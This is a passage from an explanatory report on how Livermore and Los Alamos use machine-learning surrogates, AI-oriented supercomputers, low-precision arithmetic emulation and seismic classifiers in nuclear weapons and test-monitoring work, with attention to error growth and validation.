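| Absorption, Planck mean | 0.16 (6.1) | 6.9 (33) | 1.1 (3.6) |
| Absorption, Rosseland mean | 0.19 (8.8) | 9.9 (54) | 3.3 (7.4) |
| Emission | 0.24 (3.9) | 8.1 (43) | 1.3 (12.7) |

The idealised radiation followed a formula with two adjustable numbers, so 30,000 samples covered the possibilities thoroughly. Realistic radiation varies in many more ways, and the first data set of about 10,000 examples left gaps. To produce the larger set of about 78,000, Kluth and colleagues saved the radiation ten times as often during each run and varied the laser pulses at random. They also trained a separate network for matter above 300 electronvolts (about 3.5 million degrees), and the last column covers only that matter. In the comparison they show, temperatures in HYDRA then came within 1 per cent of those from the original method.

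In *Transfer Learning as a Method to Reproduce High-Fidelity NLTE Opacities in Simulations* (2022), Vander Wal, McClarren and Humbird tried to improve the physics as well as the speed. They trained a network on 26,000 calculations with a simple atomic model of 1,849 levels, then adjusted it with 1,000 calculations from a detailed model of 25,903 levels. At the rates they report, generating both sets takes less than 18 hours, while 26,000 detailed calculations would take more than five days. An earlier paper, *Transfer Learning of High-Fidelity Opacity Spectra in Autoencoders and Surrogate Models* (2022), reports median errors of 3 to 4 per cent with as few as 50 detailed samples.

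Inside HYDRA, the adjusted network calculated opacities 19.4 times faster than the detailed model. Since opacities took 96 per cent of the run time, the whole simulation should run about 11 times faster. Vander Wal and colleagues timed their network against Cretin as HYDRA normally runs it. They warn that the published version of the earlier work, *Deep learning for NLTE spectral opacities* (Kluth, Humbird and colleagues, 2020), ran Cretin in a way that slowed it down, which made the network's advantage look larger.

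The network's prediction of the peak radiation temperature at the inner surface of the hohlraum, which is the number designers most want and one that experiments can measure, was typically wrong by 1 to 3 per cent. Across all cells and times, however, the mean error in radiation temperature was 26.9 per cent. The errors were largest near the front of the advancing heat, where conditions change quickly and the training data contained few examples. Vander Wal and colleagues tested the network on the same ten laser pulses that supplied its training data, so its error on a new pulse could be larger.

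More recent work has a similar weakness. In *Opacity predictions in plasmas under stellar conditions using deep learning*, Benredjem and Pain (2026) used a neural network to predict the spectra of iron and nickel from temperature and density. Its predictions agreed well with the full calculation except for hot nickel, where a very large number of new transitions appears in part of the spectrum. The cases that require the most computation may therefore also be the hardest for a network to learn.

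### Forces between atoms

Materials simulations allow a different kind of substitution. A molecular dynamics program repeatedly calculates the force on each atom and moves the atom a tiny distance. The most reliable forces come from quantum mechanics, usually through density functional theory (DFT), which calculates the arrangement of electrons around the atoms. The computing time for standard DFT grows with the cube of the number of atoms, so ten times as many atoms take a thousand times as long.

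A machine-learned interatomic potential replaces the quantum calculation. It takes numbers that describe how an atom's neighbours are arranged and outputs the energy and the forces. It is trained on DFT results for many small groups of atoms. An atom is influenced mostly by the atoms closest to it, so a potential trained on small groups can work on a large piece of material. The physicists Jörg Behler and Michele Parrinello introduced the neural-network version in 2007.

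Vorberger and colleagues call the speed-up "massive" and the accuracy close to that of the quantum calculation, but give no general figure for either. The speed-up grows with the size of the simulation. Going from 100 atoms to a million multiplies the computation needed for standard DFT by a trillion, but only by about 10,000 for a potential that depends only on neighbouring atoms. Current potentials can simulate millions of atoms, and some simpler ones billions, for tens of nanoseconds, about as long as a shock-compression experiment. Researchers have used such simulations to study diamond at the pressures inside planets, up to and beyond its melting point.

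Researchers use the potential to calculate a material's equation of state, viscosity or strength, and the large code reads these from a table instead of running the potential itself. An error in the table affects every simulation that uses it. A potential trained only on forces leaves out the electrons, which is one source of error. In very hot matter many electrons absorb energy, which changes the forces, so researchers train a separate potential for each temperature or add the electron temperature as an input. DFT is itself an approximation, so even a potential that matched it exactly would reproduce its errors.

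Los Alamos has tried to replace a larger part of materials modelling, simulating how materials break. Its fracture model has 3 billion parameters and covers five materials, including tungsten, steel and a plastic-bonded explosive, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025). The model was trained on simulations of materials under different loads and predicts crack patterns and time to failure. The laboratory calls the results preliminary and gives no error figures.

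### Control of the mesh

The third substitution changes how the code handles its grid of cells, the mesh, without changing the physics. If the cells move with the material, they follow the boundary between two materials precisely, but in a swirling flow they twist until one turns inside out and the simulation crashes. *High-Order Mesh r-Adaptivity with Tangential Relaxation and Guaranteed Mesh Validity* (2026) describes the three-stage cycle that Arbitrary Lagrangian-Eulerian (ALE) codes use to avoid this. The mesh first moves with the material. The code then "relaxes" the mesh into a better shape and transfers the density, energy and other quantities to the new cells. Each transfer blurs the details slightly, so the code has to relax the mesh enough to prevent a crash without losing too much accuracy.

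Users have traditionally chosen the amount of relaxation for each simulation by hand. As a precaution, they often relax the mesh too much, according to *Using reinforcement learning to automate mesh management for HYDRA simulations*. Livermore has tried several ways of automating the choice. *Developing a Learning Algorithm-Generated Empirical Relaxer* describes an early one based on a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. In *DISTLR*, Kallman, Domyancic and colleagues replaced hand-written rules in KULL, another Livermore code, with random forests trained on coarse meshes for use on finer ones.

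Jiang, Gallagher and colleagues (2019), in *A deep learning framework for mesh relaxation in arbitrary Lagrangian-Eulerian simulations*, trained a neural network on simulations that expert users had set up. Such a network takes the state of the mesh as input and outputs where to relax it. *Using Machine Learning to Automate Mesh Management for HYDRA Simulations* reports that a network imitating experts' choices for two-dimensional hohlraums reached an accuracy of 98.73 per cent. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often relaxation is needed. If only 1 per cent of cells needed it, a useless network that never relaxed any of them would still be 99 per cent accurate. Whether the simulation finishes and how much detail it keeps would be better measures.

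This work became part of the Vidya project, which Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory formed in 2019 to bring together several machine-learning efforts funded by ASC. Vidya's mesh relaxer learns by trial and error, running a simulation, detecting where the mesh tangles and trying again until the simulation finishes. It mostly saves users' time, because they would otherwise have to find the tangle, change the settings and restart after each crash. Katie Lewis, who leads the project, also expects automation to make the results "more objective". The longer-term plan is a "virtual design assistant" that would automate more of the design process by 2030, so that one expert could do more of it alone.

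A bad decision about the mesh is usually less dangerous than a wrong opacity. A tangled mesh stops the simulation, so the user notices. Too much relaxation is harder to spot, but repeating the run on a finer mesh can reveal it. A wrong opacity can produce a smooth, plausible result, and a finer mesh would not reveal the error.

### How small errors grow

Suppose that an opacity network makes a cell 0.1 per cent too hot in one time step. The next step starts from the wrong temperature, so the network receives a wrong input and also adds a new error of its own. A simple model of this is

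$$e_{n+1} = g\,e_n + 0.1$$

where $e_n$ is the error in per cent after $n$ steps, and $g$ is the factor by which one step multiplies the error that is already there. The result depends almost entirely on whether $g$ is above or below one.

| Factor $g$ | Error after 10 steps (%) | After 50 steps (%) | After 100 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1.00 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 1.05 | 1.3 | 21 | 261 |

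An ordinary accuracy test gives the network correct inputs one at a time, so it would find an error of 0.1 per cent in all three cases and could not show which network will make a long simulation inaccurate. The errors in the example are all in the same direction. Random errors partly cancel out when $g$ is one or less, but they still grow when $g$ is greater than one. Low-precision arithmetic on AI chips can add rounding errors to those of the network.

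Nam, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Latent Space Dynamics Identification for Time-Dependent NLTE Atomic Kinetics*, observed this kind of failure in a model of tin plasma. Their network compresses the populations of 1,583 groups of atomic states into three numbers, $z$, and a simple equation moves these forward in time:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = a + Az + Bu$$

Here $u$ is the temperature and density of the plasma, and training sets the values of $a$, $A$ and $B$. The matrix $A$ plays the role of $g$. Deviations shrink with time if all its eigenvalues have negative real parts, and some grow if any eigenvalue has a positive real part. Nam and colleagues trained one version with a penalty that pushes these real parts below zero and one without it. Both fitted the training data about equally well from moment to moment. When they ran the models forward, the version without the penalty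 diverged even within the four nanoseconds that the training data covered, while the version with the penalty stayed stable beyond that period.

A stable model can still settle on the wrong answer, so Nam and colleagues added a second constraint, which compares the model's final state under constant conditions with about 200 steady states from the full calculation. They also penalised the network when the atomic populations did not add up to the correct total. The finished model predicted the average charge of the ions to within about 2 per cent. It ran in less than 0.04 seconds, which is 50,000 to 100,000 times faster than the full calculation, which takes tens of minutes to hours.

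The model has not yet run inside a radiation-hydrodynamics code. Nam and colleagues supplied the temperature and density from outside and ignored the effect of the plasma's own radiation. In a full code, the populations would change the radiation, which would change the temperature, which would change the populations again. The constraint on $A$ guarantees that the model is stable by itself, but the model and code together could still be unstable. Because the surrounding code keeps track of the total energy, a wrong opacity can send energy to the wrong place or at the wrong speed, but it cannot create any.

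Such a constraint also has to suit the physics. The atomic populations in a plasma settle down when conditions stay constant, so it makes sense to force a model to do the same. But in a burning fusion capsule, or where two fluids mix violently, small differences grow, so a surrogate that damped them would give wrong results even though it was stable.

### The 2023 strategy

Ahrens, Debardeleben and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy 2023*, explain how ASC intends to use such methods on warheads. The authors come from the weapons laboratories and NNSA, and NNSA released the document in March 2024. They divide a warhead's life into four stages:

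- **Discovery.** Machine learning would combine experiments and simulations at several scales to find new materials, such as high explosives that are safer to handle.
- **Design exploration and optimisation.** Surrogates would let designers compare many more options and look for parts that are cheaper, longer-lasting or easier to make.
- **Manufacturing and certification.** Software would screen materials and parts for defects, much as it helps doctors read medical scans.
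- **Maintenance and surveillance.** Programs would compare measurements from ageing weapons with their digital twins and help trace the causes of defects.

For the design stage, Ahrens and colleagues say that surrogates have been "up to three orders of magnitude faster" than direct simulation, with limited loss of accuracy. They do not name the surrogates or give the errors. A thousandfold gain is plausible for a network that replaces a whole simulation, as in the ignition forecast. It is much less plausible for a network that replaces a single part, because even if the network ran instantly, that part would have to have taken at least 99.9 per cent of the original run time. The opacity calculations in HYDRA took 96 per cent. Designers who want the full speed-up would therefore have to replace the whole simulation, and lose the equations that keep the rest of the calculation physical.

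In their strategy, Ahrens and colleagues estimate that a sufficiently accurate model typically needs tens of thousands to millions of training samples. The United States has records of only about a thousand nuclear tests, on many different designs. The researchers propose to fill the gap with simulations, and to build known physical laws into the models to reduce the number of training examples needed. This is reasonable, but the models will inherit the simulations' errors wherever there are no measurements to correct them.

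Until researchers solve the problems of trust, the strategy limits AI in high-consequence decisions to "validated solutions" or to work in which a human takes part. Human involvement suits a program that proposes designs or flags a suspicious part, because an expert can examine each result. It offers little protection for a network inside a simulation code, because nobody can review 100 million opacities, and an expert who sees only the final result may not notice that some of them were wrong. These networks must therefore rely on validation, and the strategy does not define how much is enough.

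### Validation without nuclear tests

The decisive validation experiment for a complete warhead would be a nuclear explosion. The laboratories instead have to rely on old tests, smaller experiments and the full simulation codes.

The old test records cover whole weapons, but they are few, and they omit whatever nobody thought to measure at the time. A record also loses much of its value as a check once developers have used it to adjust a code or train a network. Developers can hold some records back for checking, but a few correct predictions are weak evidence that a model is reliable. Suppose ten old tests resemble a certain design and the developers hold back three. A model that is wrong in 63 per cent of such cases would still get all three right about one time in twenty. The records also describe weapons with younger plutonium than today's and sometimes with parts that factories no longer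 make in the same way.

Smaller experiments can supply new data, and they have revealed errors in simulations. *Resolving discrepancies in bang-time predictions for indirect-drive ICF experiments on the NIF* (2025) compares simulations of hohlraums with measurements. The simulated gold plasma emitted too many X-rays, and for most of the experiments the researchers had to multiply its opacity by 0.87 to get good agreement. They call this correction a "blunt instrument" because it also changes the emission from parts of the hohlraum that may have been simulated correctly. A network trained on the uncorrected opacities would have reproduced the excess emission, and comparing it with the code would not have exposed the error.

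The NIF researchers could find their correction because they could fire the laser and measure the X-rays. Each permitted experiment covers only part of what happens in a weapon, so two errors in a code may cancel when it simulates the experiment but not when it simulates the weapon. For instance, an opacity that is too low might make up for a simulated laser pulse that is slightly too weak. A warhead contains no laser, so a weapon simulation would have no laser error to offset the opacity error.

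Checking a surrogate against the full code is the easiest of the three. Researchers can choose any design and any conditions, including those of a nuclear explosion, and can repeat the check as often as their computers allow. If the surrogate agrees closely with the code, much of the evidence for the code also applies to the surrogate. A surrogate may even improve simulations, since Vander Wal and colleagues used one to make detailed atomic physics fast enough for routine use. But the comparison cannot reveal errors that the code and the surrogate share. It also takes a lot of computing time where people most want a surrogate, because the full code is slow there.

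Searching for new designs makes these checks more important. Vorberger and colleagues warn that surrogates can "fail dramatically" when they extrapolate. Even if the surrogate's average error is small, a program that compares 100,000 designs will tend to choose ones that the surrogate overrates. Running the full code on the best candidates would catch many of these mistakes, but it would not catch designs that look good because the code itself is wrong under conditions that no experiment has reached.

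The problem is therefore smaller for existing warheads than for new ones. In the yearly assessment of an existing warhead, a surrogate can stay close to designs the United States has tested, and the main uncertainty is how the parts have aged. Ahrens and colleagues also want to use faster calculation to explore designs that previously took too much computing time. The further those designs are from the tested ones, the less useful the old test records are for finding errors in the surrogate or the code.

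## The supercomputers and the shift to AI chips

Simulation codes and neural networks need different levels of numerical precision. A physics code usually stores each number in 64 bits, enough for about 16 decimal digits. AI developers train neural networks with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which hold about three digits at best. Chip makers earn far more from AI than from simulation, so they now design mainly for low-precision arithmetic, and NNSA has to choose the chips for its next supercomputers from what they sell.

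### Four machines

A central processing unit (CPU) handles varied instructions, while a graphics processing unit (GPU) performs the same operation on many numbers at once. The government owns the four machines below, which use both types of chip. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) built the first two and is building the others.

| Machine | Laboratory | Main chips | Use | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
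| El Capitan | Livermore | AMD MI300A | Classified weapons work | Deployed 2024, classified since 2025 |
| Venado | Los Alamos | NVIDIA Grace CPUs and Hopper GPUs | AI and simulation, now classified | Installed 2024 |
| Mission | Los Alamos | NVIDIA Vera CPUs and Rubin GPUs | Classified weapons work | Full deployment 2027–2028 |
| Vision | Los Alamos | NVIDIA Vera CPUs and Rubin GPUs | Unclassified science | Full deployment 2027–2028 |

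All three weapons laboratories share El Capitan. It solves a standard set of linear equations at 1.809 exaflops (1.809 quintillion 64-bit operations per second), according to TOP500 (2026), which ranks the world's fastest supercomputers. El Capitan led that ranking until June 2026, when LineShine, a Chinese machine, overtook it with 2.198 exaflops. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reported that El Capitan was still second in November. Brad Wallin, who runs Livermore's weapons programme, told SIGNAL Media that El Capitan is about 20 times faster than its predecessor. His staff have also begun to use its 44,000 GPUs for AI, although the laboratory did not buy it for that purpose.

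Venado now runs OpenAI's language models as well as the laboratory's own software. Vision will take over Venado's open scientific work, and Mission will replace Crossroads, Los Alamos's current machine for classified simulation. When the laboratory announced the two machines in October 2025, it expected both to be running in 2027. The Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026) now gives 2027 and 2028 for full deployment. The first part of Mission, a two-rack system called Starlight, is due at Los Alamos by the end of 2026, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026).

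HPE (2025) says that Mission and Vision are part of a $370 million investment by the department, and that Mission will have four times the performance of the system it replaces. Besides its GPUs, Mission will have 2,300 standalone CPUs, according to NVIDIA. A smaller machine, Veritas, will serve the laboratory's in-house research.

### How rounding errors build up

Computers store most scientific numbers in a binary version of scientific notation, with some bits for the digits and others for the sign and the exponent. A shorter format leaves fewer bits for the digits, so the computer has to round more. The table gives the largest relative error from rounding a number once within each format's normal range. It also gives the peak speeds of three NVIDIA chips in teraflops (trillions of operations per second), taken from *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with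 FP8 Quantization* (Uchino, Ozaki and Imamura, 2026).

| Format | Bits for digits | Largest rounding error | B200 | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 (64-bit) | 53 | 0.00000000000001% | 37 | 1.2 | 33 |
| FP16 (16-bit) | 11 | 0.05% | 2,250 | 2,250 | 4,000 |
| BF16 (16-bit) | 8 | 0.4% | 2,250 | 2,250 | 4,000 |
| FP8 (8-bit) | 4 | 6% | 4,500 | 4,500 | 17,500 |
| FP4 (4-bit) | 2 | 20% | 9,000 | 14,000 | 35,000 |

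Suppose a program starts with a temperature of 1 and adds 0.001 at each of 1,000 steps, so the temperature should end at 2. Between 1 and 2, FP16 can only represent numbers spaced 1/1,024 apart, or about 0.00098. The program therefore rounds 1.001 to 1.00098, and it loses the same amount at every later step. The temperature ends at 1.977, 1.2 per cent too low, although no single rounding changed it by more than 0.0025 per cent.

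Smaller steps make this worse. If the program takes 2,500 steps of 0.0004 instead, each addition is less than half the gap between neighbouring numbers, so the program rounds the result back to 1 every time and the temperature never rises. This is a problem for physics codes, which often need very small time steps.

Uchino and colleagues use a standard limit on the error when a computer adds up $k$ numbers $v_1, \ldots, v_k$:

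$$|\text{error}| \le (k-1)\,u \sum_{i=1}^{k} |v_i|$$

Here $u$ is the largest relative rounding error, about $1.1 \times 10^{-16}$ in 64-bit arithmetic. The first example adds 1,001 numbers with a total of 2, so the 64-bit error is at most $2.2 \times 10^{-13}$. In FP16 the same formula gives a limit of almost 1, about as large as the whole temperature rise.

The physics can amplify rounding errors, just as it can amplify the errors of an opacity network. If each step multiplies the errors by 1.05, they can reach 1 per cent after 15 steps in 16-bit arithmetic (FP16), but only after about 600 steps in 64-bit arithmetic. Neural networks tolerate low-precision numbers better because training is already noisy and keeps correcting itself. AI chips also usually add the products of these numbers in 32 bits, which avoids much of the error in the temperature example.

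### Why headline speeds mislead

El Capitan has scored 16.7 exaflops on a mixed-precision benchmark, which does most of its arithmetic with low-precision numbers and then refines the answer. That is almost ten times its 64-bit score at the time, which was 1.742 exaflops according to HotHardware's *AMD-Powered El Capitan Supercomputer Rips 17.41 PetaFLOPS To Stay #1 Globally*. The choice of test can also reverse a ranking. LineShine beats El Capitan in 64-bit arithmetic but scores 7.92 exaflops in mixed precision, less than half of El Capitan's score.

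The gap is even larger in a Department of Energy presentation on the Genesis Mission, which lists the combined speed of the department's supercomputers as more than 4 zettaflops (4,000 exaflops). A footnote adds that these are low-precision operations. In TOP500's 64-bit test, the department's three fastest machines reach a combined 4.2 exaflops, about a thousandth of that total. The total covers more machines, but these three draw 93 megawatts, compared with about 230 for all of them, so most of the difference must come from the type of operation. A single Rubin chip's 4-bit speed is likewise over 1,000 times its 64-bit speed.

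A supercomputer with a high 64-bit score can still run physics codes slowly. Many weapons codes spend much of their time waiting for data. On a benchmark that spends much of its time moving data to and from memory, El Capitan reaches 17.41 petaflops, or 0.6 per cent of its theoretical 64-bit peak of 2.821 exaflops.

### A small customer

Numbers with fewer bits take up less memory and need simpler circuits. Multiplying two 53-bit numbers by long multiplication requires 2,809 single-bit products, while multiplying two 4-bit numbers requires 16. A chip maker can therefore fit many more low-precision multipliers into the same area. AI customers want as many of these as possible and would rather not give up space to 64-bit circuits.

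NVIDIA's B300, a newer version of the B200, is over 50 per cent faster in FP4 but has only a thirtieth of the B200's speed in 64-bit arithmetic. Rubin recovers most of that loss but is no faster than older chips at 64-bit work. Los Alamos expects each Rubin GPU to be over 12 times faster for AI than the Hopper GPUs in Venado. For ordinary 64-bit operations, however, Hopper reaches 34 teraflops and Rubin 33, according to Wccftech's *AMD MI430X Is The “Highest Performance” FP64 GPU Ever Built*. Hopper also has special circuits that multiply 64-bit matrices (tables of numbers) at 67 teraflops.

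A National Academies committee warned NNSA in *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023) that the agency could no longer steer this market. Supercomputer orders are too small and rare, and the largest cloud companies now design chips they do not sell. The committee also doubted that low-precision chips with little fast memory would suit NNSA's codes. It told the agency that "business-as-usual will not be adequate" and asked for a computing roadmap, with independent review, within a year.

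The committee recommended pursuing several strategies at once. For example, the laboratories could adopt commercial AI hardware and develop mathematical methods to suit it. They could also work with manufacturers on special circuits for the operations that weapons codes use most. NNSA would also need new ways to buy computers. The National Academies considered having the laboratories assemble their own machines, building private systems with cloud companies, or paying defence contractors to do the job at higher cost. Physics simulation would remain the core of the weapons programme, with AI as a complement.

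NNSA has mostly joined them. By April 2023, Livermore was exploring cloud and high-performance computing with Amazon, according to StatNano (2023), which put the laboratory's next large machine at around 2030. Los Alamos worked with NVIDIA on the Vera CPU, concentrating on fast memory and irregular calculations. This gives the laboratory some influence over a commercial product, but the committee had proposed going further and building circuits around weapons codes. The committee had also warned about relying on one company, HPE, to assemble the country's largest machines. NNSA has since chosen HPE for both Mission and Vision.

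The market has continued to move away from traditional supercomputing. Only 27 of the 500 machines on the November 2026 list were new, the fewest in its history. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) links this to AI data centres, which are absorbing new hardware.

But slow progress in 64-bit arithmetic may hurt weapons codes less than these figures suggest. According to measurements in the National Academies' report, 64-bit arithmetic accounts for only 2 to 7 per cent of the operations in Los Alamos's hydrodynamics codes, Flag and xRAGE, and 26 per cent in its PartiSN code, which calculates how radiation travels. Memory is more often the bottleneck. Intel processors with faster memory ran Flag and xRAGE about eight times faster, without any changes to the codes.

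This probably helps explain why Los Alamos is buying so many standalone CPUs. In the laboratory's early tests, Vera was over three times faster than the CPUs in Crossroads on a program that simulates heat transfer by radiation. Memory in AI chips is also getting faster. Rubin can move 22 terabytes per second, compared with 7.7 for the B200. A code limited by memory speed could therefore run faster on Rubin than on the B200, even though Rubin's 64-bit arithmetic is slightly slower.

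### Rebuilding 64-bit results from short numbers

For codes that do need fast 64-bit arithmetic, the main technical answer is emulation, which combines many low-precision operations into one high-precision result. The leading method, the Ozaki scheme, does this for matrix multiplication. It works like long multiplication with blocks of digits. To calculate 1,234 × 5,678, for instance, one can split the numbers into 12 and 34, and 56 and 78:

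$$1234 \times 5678 = (12 \times 56)\cdot 10^4 + (12 \times 78 + 34 \times 56)\cdot 10^2 + 34 \times 78 = 7{,}006{,}652$$

Each small product is exact, and so is the final answer. But splitting each number into $S$ pieces requires $S^2$ multiplications. For 64-bit accuracy with FP8 numbers, the original scheme needs 11 pieces and therefore 121 matrix multiplications. Skipping the smallest products reduces this to 66 but loses some accuracy.

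A newer version, Ozaki-II, works with remainders instead. To multiply 12 by 13, for example, it could divide each number by 5, 7 and 9. The first number leaves remainders of 2, 5 and 3, and the second leaves 3, 6 and 4. Multiplying each pair of remainders and dividing by the same divisor again leaves 1, 2 and 3. Because 5, 7 and 9 share no factors and multiply to 315, only one whole number from 0 to 314 has those remainders, and it is the product, 156. With larger divisors, the calculation can recover far larger products while handling only small numbers.

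Ozaki-II needs 14 divisors, and so 14 matrix multiplications, if the chip uses 8-bit whole numbers (INT8). Uchino and colleagues adapted it to FP8, which takes 36 multiplications, because NVIDIA has also cut INT8 speed, from 4,500 trillion operations per second on the B200 to 150 on the B300. Dividing each format's speed on the B300 by the number of multiplications gives an upper limit of about 11 teraflops for INT8 emulation and 125 for FP8. Both limits are well above the 1.2 teraflops the chip reaches without emulation.

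Measured gains depend on the chip and the size of the problem. Uchino and colleagues tested both versions on a B200. For result matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, INT8 emulation ran 1.3 to 3.9 times as fast as the chip's own 64-bit arithmetic, and FP8 emulation ran 0.7 to 1.9 times as fast. With 1,024 rows and columns, both ran only 0.1 to 0.7 times as fast, because splitting and reassembling the numbers took too long.

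NVIDIA's own researchers report larger gains on the RTX Pro 6000, a chip with weak 64-bit hardware. *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores* (Schwarz, Bayraktar and colleagues, 2025) reports speed-ups of up to 13.2 times on that chip and up to 2.3 times on the GB200, a close relative of the B200. In a complete calculation, which broke a matrix down into simpler ones, the speed-up on the RTX Pro 6000 was at most 3.7 times. Matrix multiplication was only part of the work, and the program used extra pieces where accuracy required them.

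NVIDIA advertises 200 teraflops of emulated 64-bit matrix multiplication for its Rubin chip, about six times the speed of the chip's 64-bit circuits. *Ozaki 2.5* (Matsuoka, 2026) calculates that the chip's FP8 speed would allow 473 teraflops if converting the numbers took no time. Matsuoka projects that a better conversion method would reach about 235 teraflops for large matrices, but has not yet measured this.

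### Accuracy and its limits

Emulation can be as accurate as 64-bit hardware when the numbers in a matrix are of similar size. Schwarz and colleagues multiplied matrices of random numbers between 0 and 1 and found errors comparable to those of the chip's own arithmetic. Accuracy is harder to maintain when the sizes vary widely. If one row contains both a billion and a billionth, a 64-bit format keeps about 16 digits of each. The emulated version uses one scale for the whole row, so 16 digits counted down from the billion stop short of the billionth. This loss matters if the billionth is multiplied by a very large number in the other matrix.

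In a test designed to expose this problem, emulation with a fixed number of pieces gave large errors. Schwarz and colleagues added a program that first inspects the matrices, estimates how many pieces they need and switches to the 64-bit circuits if the number is too high. With this safeguard, the errors stayed small, and the checks took less than 10 per cent of the run time. But the safeguard relies on 64-bit circuits, which manufacturers are cutting back. On a B300, a calculation that switches to them would run at no more than 1.2 teraflops.

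Failed calculations may also be harder to notice. In standard arithmetic, an impossible operation such as infinity minus infinity produces a NaN ("not a number"), which usually spreads through later results and alerts the user. The emulation of Schwarz and colleagues switches to 64-bit hardware if the input already contains a NaN or an infinity. But if the problem first arises during the multiplication, the emulation does not always produce a NaN where the hardware would. Developers of a weapons code that relies on these warnings would have to add their own checks.

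Nicholas Malaya of AMD argues that emulation works well on benchmarks but can fail in materials science and combustion codes, where small errors can greatly change the answer. He also says that emulation roughly doubles memory use, according to Dataconomy. NVIDIA's Dan Ernst accepts that emulation has gaps but considers some of them, such as the handling of positive and negative zero, unimportant to most users. Both companies have a commercial interest in the dispute. AMD plans to sell the MI430X, a GPU with about 200 teraflops of 64-bit performance in hardware, from 2027.

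The memory problem can be worse than Malaya suggests. To multiply two matrices, each with 16,384 rows and columns, INT8 emulation needs 27 gigabytes of extra working space and FP8 emulation needs 55, according to Uchino and colleagues. The two matrices and their product take up only 6.4 gigabytes. Programs can save space by working on one block at a time, but they run more slowly. Lockwood points out in *Ozaki scheme* that many scientific codes are already short of memory.

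For NNSA, the scheme's most important limit is that it speeds up only matrix multiplication. It could help with quantum calculations of the forces between atoms, which use large matrices. It would do little for Flag or xRAGE, which mostly update each cell from its neighbours and are limited by memory speed. The standard TOP500 test consists mainly of matrix multiplication, so emulation could improve a machine's result far more than it speeds up those codes. Matsuoka projects that 10,000 Rubin GPUs could reach about 1.9 exaflops on the test with emulation, slightly more than El Capitan achieves with 44,000 GPUs. Without emulation, they could reach at most 0.33 exaflops.

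## Pattern recognition: detecting nuclear activity and inspecting parts

Software that looks for patterns in measurements often needs no supercomputer. A neural network that tells earthquakes from explosions can fit into 1.2 megabytes and run on an ordinary computer. Getting training data is harder, because detectors need examples of events that hardly ever happen and that somebody may be trying to hide. Developers of a surrogate model, by comparison, can get more examples by running more simulations. The Department of Energy hopes AI will give "early and reliable" warning of illicit nuclear work. In published tests, detectors sort common events well but have trouble finding rare ones without raising many false alarms. The laboratories use similar methods to find flaws in manufactured parts, where an inspector can check the software's result by X-raying the part.

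### Earthquakes and explosions

In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other and send out strong shear waves, or S waves. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction and produces mostly compression waves, or P waves. Analysts have long compared the strength of the two wave types to tell explosions from earthquakes, but below about magnitude 3, earthquakes and mining blasts recorded at nearby stations can look much the same.

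In *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination* (2025), Kharita, Denolle and colleagues at the University of Washington tested several ways to classify seismic recordings. They used about 200,000 recordings of more than 70,000 events in the Pacific Northwest, which analysts had sorted into earthquakes, explosions, surface events (such as rockfalls and avalanches) and noise. Some of their models were random forests, which used measured features of each recording. Others were convolutional neural networks, which slide small filters across an image or signal to detect local patterns. The best of these used spectrograms, images that show how strongly the ground shook at each frequency over time.

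The test set contained 2,000 recordings of each type, none from an event in the training data. Several stations record the same earthquake, so without this separation a network could score well by recognising events from its training data. The best spectrogram network classified over 92 per cent of the recordings correctly, compared with 89 per cent for the best random forest. A second network, QuakeXNet-2D, also scored over 92 per cent on data from outside the main collection, which included landslides in other parts of the world and blasts recorded at close range. It can scan a day of recordings from one station in nine seconds.

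These scores are good, but they come from a test with equal numbers of earthquakes and explosions. In the original collection, earthquakes outnumber explosions by roughly ten to one. If the network mistakes the same share of earthquakes for explosions there, it will produce about ten times as many false explosions for each real one. Kharita and colleagues also found that analysts had probably mislabelled a small portion of the data, and the analysts had classed events near known quarries as explosions partly because of their location. A network trained on such labels may learn what blasts from particular quarries look like at particular stations, which would not help it recognise an explosion elsewhere.

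A quarry blast is usually a series of small charges fired with short delays, while a nuclear device releases its energy all at once. *Limits of explosion discrimination for monitoring efforts with machine learning* (Barama and Kong, 2025) describes a Livermore classifier trained on actual nuclear explosions. One branch of the network takes in the recorded P wave, and the other takes in physical quantities already known to be informative, such as the radiated energy, the dominant frequency and whether the ground first moved up or down. Supplying these quantities should reduce the number of examples the network needs, because it does not have to learn them from the data. The classifier then labels each station's recording as an earthquake, an underground nuclear explosion or noise. It extends the approach in *Combining Deep Learning with Physics Based Features in Explosion-Earthquake Discrimination*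 (2022). Barama and Kong give no accuracy figures in their summary, but they say they are testing the classifier on unusual explosions that it might misclassify, to find its limits.

All these classifiers need a reasonably clear recording. At Los Alamos, Carmichael, Delbridge and Alfaro-Diaz studied how well a detector picks out an explosion that overlaps with an earthquake. They used a correlator, which slides a template of a known explosion along the incoming signal and raises an alarm when the two match closely enough. They scaled down recordings of real explosions in Nevada to imitate smaller ones, then added them to recordings of background noise or earthquakes. Against ordinary noise, the correlator detected a shallowly buried 1.7-ton explosion 97 per cent of the time. When an earthquake struck within 100 seconds and about 250 kilometres of the explosion, the rate fell to 37 per cent,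 according to the Seismological Society of America's *Could Seismic Signals from Earthquakes Mask the Signals of an Underground Explosion?* (2025).

The finding contradicts a 2012 report that earthquakes could not hide explosions. But 1.7 tons is only about one nine-thousandth of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Can earthquakes hide underground explosions?* (2025) adds that an earthquake can hide an explosion only if just one group of seismometers is close enough to detect the explosion and no radioactive material leaks out of the ground. More than one group would be close enough to detect most tests large enough to be militarily useful.

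### Gamma rays from hidden sources

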